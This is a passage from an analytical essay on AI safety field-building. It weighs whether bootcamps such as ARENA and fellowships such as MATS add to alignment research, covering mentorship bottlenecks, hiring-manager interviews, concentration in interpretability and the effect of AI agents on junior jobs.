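Bergal concedes that capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to the public, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She names Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor later convicted of fraud, as a substantial negative in the history of groups concerned with catastrophic risk. Her best guess is that the good has outweighed the harm, but she does not argue for this in detail.

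Several readers on LessWrong worried that these programmes supply people to companies that are making AI more powerful. The concern applies particularly to bootcamps, because they teach general skills. One commenter replied that with a hypothetical 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The same commenter noted that only 1.4% of respondents to MATS's alumni survey worked on capabilities.

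That was one person out of 72, and alumni who had gone into capabilities work may have been less willing to reply. A commenter from MATS later put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at 8:1, which is lower but still strongly favours safety. Counting job titles can't answer another reader's objection that the labels themselves mislead, since research that makes today's models more dependable can help companies deploy them faster.

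A broader version of the argument is that worries about AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so have probably done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought this plausible but said that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it with decades of public warning. The argument is mostly about the past. Today, a bootcamp that trains 30 people adds very little to an industry of this size, but proportionally much more to alignment research.

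Another commenter guessed that perhaps half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and said they would put less money into early-stage training. Others answered that newcomers will use the same systems to learn faster, and that much of the field's value lies outside research. The second point supports funding a policy fellowship more than it supports funding ARENA, which trains people for technical jobs. If AI agents can soon do most of what a junior research engineer does, a course in research engineering will need to teach people to direct and check those agents.

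Shlegeris, who has tried both training and research at Redwood, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two approaches to getting more technical safety research done. Redwood mainly employs researchers, while MATS brings new ones into the field. He thought it very unclear which had worked better, but called MATS "at the very least competitive" and said its record had discredited the kind of reasoning that would have discouraged people from working on it early. This is a real concession from the head of a research organisation, but MATS is a fellowship with mentors, not a bootcamp. Bergal lists ARENA among the kinds of programme that tend to work, but her examples of what would be most useful now don't include technical bootcamps. They are retreats, conferences, media projects, introductory workshops for influential people and programmes for mid-career professionals.

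## What employers need and where entrants go

A bootcamp graduate can't add much to alignment research if nobody has time to supervise them. A researcher with a year and a half at the alignment organisation FAR AI made this point in a forum comment around the start of 2023, while Redwood was running REMIX. Newcomers could train for a few months at MLAB, REMIX or MATS, the researcher wrote, but the organisations they hoped to join could take only a few people a year. Many then tried independent research on a grant. The researcher doubted that many of them would become senior this way, because they had nobody experienced to learn from.

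Someone replied that a field gets senior researchers by training junior ones, and guessed that the best juniors could lead teams after a year or two of research. If that were typical, the people who trained in 2022 should have eased the shortage of senior researchers by about 2024. Employers still complained of it at the end of 2025, so either people take longer to become senior or the number of newcomers has grown as fast as the number of senior researchers.

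Careers advisers at 80,000 Hours answered a similar complaint online in about 2023. They agreed that the shortage of mentors reduced the value of one more person trying to enter technical AI safety, but said it was still often worth trying for someone well suited to it. They thought the problem was much smaller for people who came through academia or software engineering than for those who relied on the effective altruism movement's fellowships. Many ARENA participants are engineers or doctoral students, so one of those routes is already open to them. The advisers added that machine learning skills are useful in other careers, which is more reassuring for participants than for funders who are paying for alignment researchers.

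### What hiring managers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. He describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The interviewees said they had plenty of talented juniors to choose from and too few people to supervise them.

A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with the money to hire more look for people who can work almost alone. A bad hire would waste scarce supervision. Employers therefore give more weight to references from colleagues whose judgement they trust than to degrees, interviews or even publications.

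Suppose a senior researcher can spend 20 hours a week on supervision and each junior needs five. The organisation then has room for only four juniors per senior, however many good people apply. It may also have a senior post that none of those applicants has the years of experience to fill, so it can reject hundreds of juniors while that post stays empty. Training more juniors would not add to its staff until it hired another senior, who could supervise four more.

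But if a bootcamp graduate needs only four hours of supervision a week, the same senior researcher can take five juniors, and the course has created a job. This is probably the best reply to the mentorship objection, but no bootcamp organiser has published figures on it. Teichman's interviewees lend it some support, since they still wanted deeper technical training of the kind bootcamps offer. At the time, they also strongly preferred "Iterators", MATS's name for researchers who can quickly run experiments on someone else's agenda.

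Bootcamps teach less of the other skills the interviewees wanted. Frontier AI companies need people who can navigate a large production codebase, and they often fill these engineering jobs with existing staff. Employers also wanted research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. A bootcamp like ARENA, with four weeks of set exercises and a one-week project, gives participants little chance to develop it.

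Bootcamps also don't usually produce the kind of reference that employers trust. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, purely to identify good candidates, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. ARENA is about that long, and some of its teachers are working researchers. It could ask them for frank written assessments, although they could judge someone's research only by the final week's project.

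MATS has an interest in these answers. It chose the interviewees, runs a mentored fellowship, and appealed for donations at the end of the report, which concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. But Teichman also reported a finding unfavourable to MATS, that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently. He found that mentorship was not always the constraint, since some large organisations had people free to supervise but could not get approval for more posts.

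### How large is the surplus of juniors?

In April 2026 Weronika Żurek, then new to AI safety, reviewed roughly three years of published material on hiring in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) estimated that 2,000–2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. Many fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

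Acceptance rates make the surplus look bigger than it is, because people apply to several programmes. If everyone applied to ten fellowships that each accepted 3%, as many as 30% could get a place somewhere. People who complete two fellowships in a year may also appear twice in the total. Żurek could not find a good estimate of the field's size from after 2023, so there is no reliable number of jobs to compare with the number of fellows.

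Żurek also found that many fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for, which is odd if good juniors are plentiful. Perhaps few applicants are good enough, or the programmes are bad at recognising those who are. Żurek suspects that they lose many promising people more or less at random, because staff who receive thousands of applications have little time to read each one.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) estimated that when Apollo Research began hiring, far more candidates met "a reasonable bar" than it could hire, enough to start a handful of new organisations. He said that even MATS, ARENA and MLAB had to turn away many great people. His account is compatible with the later complaints if many applicants can do useful work but few can do it without help.

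If so, bootcamp graduates probably often displace other good applicants from junior jobs. The jobs that stay empty are mostly senior ones, which few people are ready for straight after a bootcamp.

Employers could settle much of this from their own records. For each job, they could report:

- how many applicants they would have been happy to hire
- how many weeks the job stayed open
- how much worse the second choice was
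- how many hours of supervision the new person needed

If mentorship is the limit, junior jobs should fill quickly from strong shortlists, senior jobs should stay open for months, and junior hiring should rise after a senior person joins. If junior jobs also stay open for months, the field is short of good juniors and bootcamps are worth more than the critics think. If junior hiring rises with new funding but not with new senior staff, the limit is money. Żurek found little systematic published evidence on these hiring patterns.

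Her review does not independently confirm Teichman's. She had been around AI safety for four months and warned that she relied heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. She concluded that new training programmes would still be useful if they recruited more senior people or prepared people for jobs that are hard to fill, such as information security specialist or research manager, which does not require being a great researcher. None of the bootcamps trains people mainly for either job.

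### More founders, and the quality of entrants

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) proposes creating more employers and argues that the field gives too little credit to people who start organisations. A new organisation can hire juniors whom existing ones have no room for, as Apollo did after Hobbhahn's time at MATS.

A new organisation increases the number of supervised juniors only if its founder brings in supervision that the field was not already using. If an experienced researcher leaves a team of four juniors to start an organisation that hires four others, the number of supervised juniors stays the same, at least at first. The gain is larger if the founder comes from outside the field or from a company that would not approve more posts. Żurek thought the field could probably use more founders but found no solid evidence of a shortage.

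More founders would make the field grow faster, which some people fear will bring in weaker researchers. Kidd replied that ARENA, MATS and funders can set high standards even if outreach attracts many weak applicants. He also pointed out that most smart people don't yet work on AI safety, so growth need not lower the average. Even if it did, he expected the field to achieve more in total. That last argument is weaker if mentors are scarce, because senior people have to spend time screening applicants.

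A commenter who hires for Lightcone answered that the typical MATS participant had already become worse over several cohorts. The commenter said that half of them couldn't really explain, by the end of the programme, why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved, while the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The acceptance rate didn't convince the commenter, because it would also fall if more people applied simply because machine learning jobs had become prestigious and well paid.

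The two were partly judging different things. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors wanted skill at carrying out research, generally in machine learning, and cared less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, but he thought this was good. MATS could therefore be getting better at finding capable engineers while admitting fewer people who understand the problem well. Bootcamps face the same risk, because coding ability is much easier to test than someone's reasons for wanting to work on alignment.

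### Do bootcamps send too many people into interpretability?

In early 2023, soon after REMIX, Redwood's own interpretability programme, a Redwood researcher wrote in a comment that too much effort might be going into interpretability. The researcher worried more about the quality of the work than about the number of people doing it.

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who had helped to run ML4Good, made the argument at length that August in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He reviewed the ways interpretability is supposed to reduce risk and argued that other methods would usually work better. For example, he thought that building systems that reason in plain English and monitoring their reasoning was a more promising way to catch an AI system deceiving people.

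Ségerie also reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability. He said that students at the last three ML4Good camps had all started out interested in it, and that hackathons on it drew about three times as many people as those on other topics. He blamed himself as well: "I have redirected too many people to it."

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the main argument. He replied that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and that interpretability was the best hope for a principled understanding of neural networks. But after seeing Ségerie's figures, he agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

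The organiser of that ARENA run objected to the use of the project count. The organiser said the projects were meant to give people engineering practice, not to steer their careers, and that participants had spent much of their time around interpretability researchers. The organiser later went into interpretability research, but said the alternative had been a job in finance, not other safety work. One person's history can't show how common this is, but if it is common, a course can bring many newcomers into interpretability without taking anyone from other safety research.

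Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, largely accepts that the field is crowded. In a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, he said it attracts a disproportionate number of people, partly because its puzzles are appealing and partly because it has better teaching materials than newer areas. 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview lists ARENA's tutorials among those materials. Nanda's view is more persuasive than a critic's would be because he has reason to want more people in his field.

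Nanda still wants more talented people in interpretability, because he thinks all of AI safety is far too small. He believes some people are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else, and that those with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area. He also thinks someone can learn interpretability for the technical practice and then work on something else. One of his MATS fellows went on to work at Redwood on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to.

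ARENA's seventh run had three guest speakers in its week on transformers and interpretability, all from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. When ARENA asked the 29 participants for their favourite part of the curriculum, 15 named interpretability, five reinforcement learning and four evaluations.

For its eighth run, ARENA added a lot of material, including exercises on AI control, why models become misaligned, and AI agents that investigate other models. But it also added more interpretability, including probes, which are simple tests for whether a concept is active inside a model. In a later review of his post, Ségerie said he was very happy that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had broadened their courses. He also admitted to scheduling interpretability early in his own seminar because students find it engaging.

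Interpretability research has changed too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards practical safety problems, including many outside mechanistic interpretability. A newcomer to an interpretability team may now do quite different work from the kind Ségerie criticised.

None of these figures shows that bootcamps cause the crowding. Participants may like interpretability best because they arrived wanting to study it, or because ARENA teaches it particularly well, and they may enjoy a week of exercises without choosing the subject as a career. The hackathon figures suggest that interpretability attracts people even without a bootcamp, although ARENA's free tutorials may have drawn some of them in. ARENA could find out more by asking participants before and after the course which area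 they plan to work in, then comparing their first jobs with those of applicants it narrowly rejected.

### What AI agents do to junior jobs

Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems took over more of it. They thought research taste and the ability to direct AI systems would become more valuable. They also found that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code without noticing.

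Some of the predicted changes had already begun. Some teams at frontier AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features on their own. The forecasts are less certain. MATS published an earlier report on hiring needs in 2024, but Teichman said MATS had not formally checked how accurate that report was.

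According to Teichman, AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that automation would largely replace those skills within a few years. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected "Connectors", people who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years. One reader worried that jobs for them might never appear. Teichman said that a typical organisation had one Connector, its founder, whose agenda everyone else worked on. Demand would have to change a lot before organisations could take on many newcomers.

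The forecast also depends on AI systems learning to judge research more slowly than they learn to carry it out. This may be true of only some parts of research taste. Choosing the next experiment on a given problem is probably easier to automate than choosing the problem, because the choice of experiment gets quick, measurable feedback. Employers may soon have less need for people who are good only at choosing the next experiment.

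AI agents are learning to do the kind of work that bootcamp graduates mostly start with, which is awkward for bootcamps. Agents could also make the mentorship bottleneck worse. Juniors usually acquire research taste by running experiments for someone who already has it. A senior researcher who can get the same experiments from agents has less reason to spend five hours a week on a junior, so the field may have fewer senior people later. But agents can also answer many of a junior's routine questions, which might let each senior researcher supervise more people. Nobody has yet published hiring figures that show which effect is larger.

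*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests that applicants learn the existing exercises before they arrive and that ARENA test them on the material. Participants would then spend most of the course on week-long research projects, since language models are getting better at explaining the material, as teaching assistants do now. They would get more practice choosing research questions, which is closer to what employers say they want. But a week is rarely long enough to find out whether a question was worth asking, and the change would shut out people who struggle to learn the material alone.
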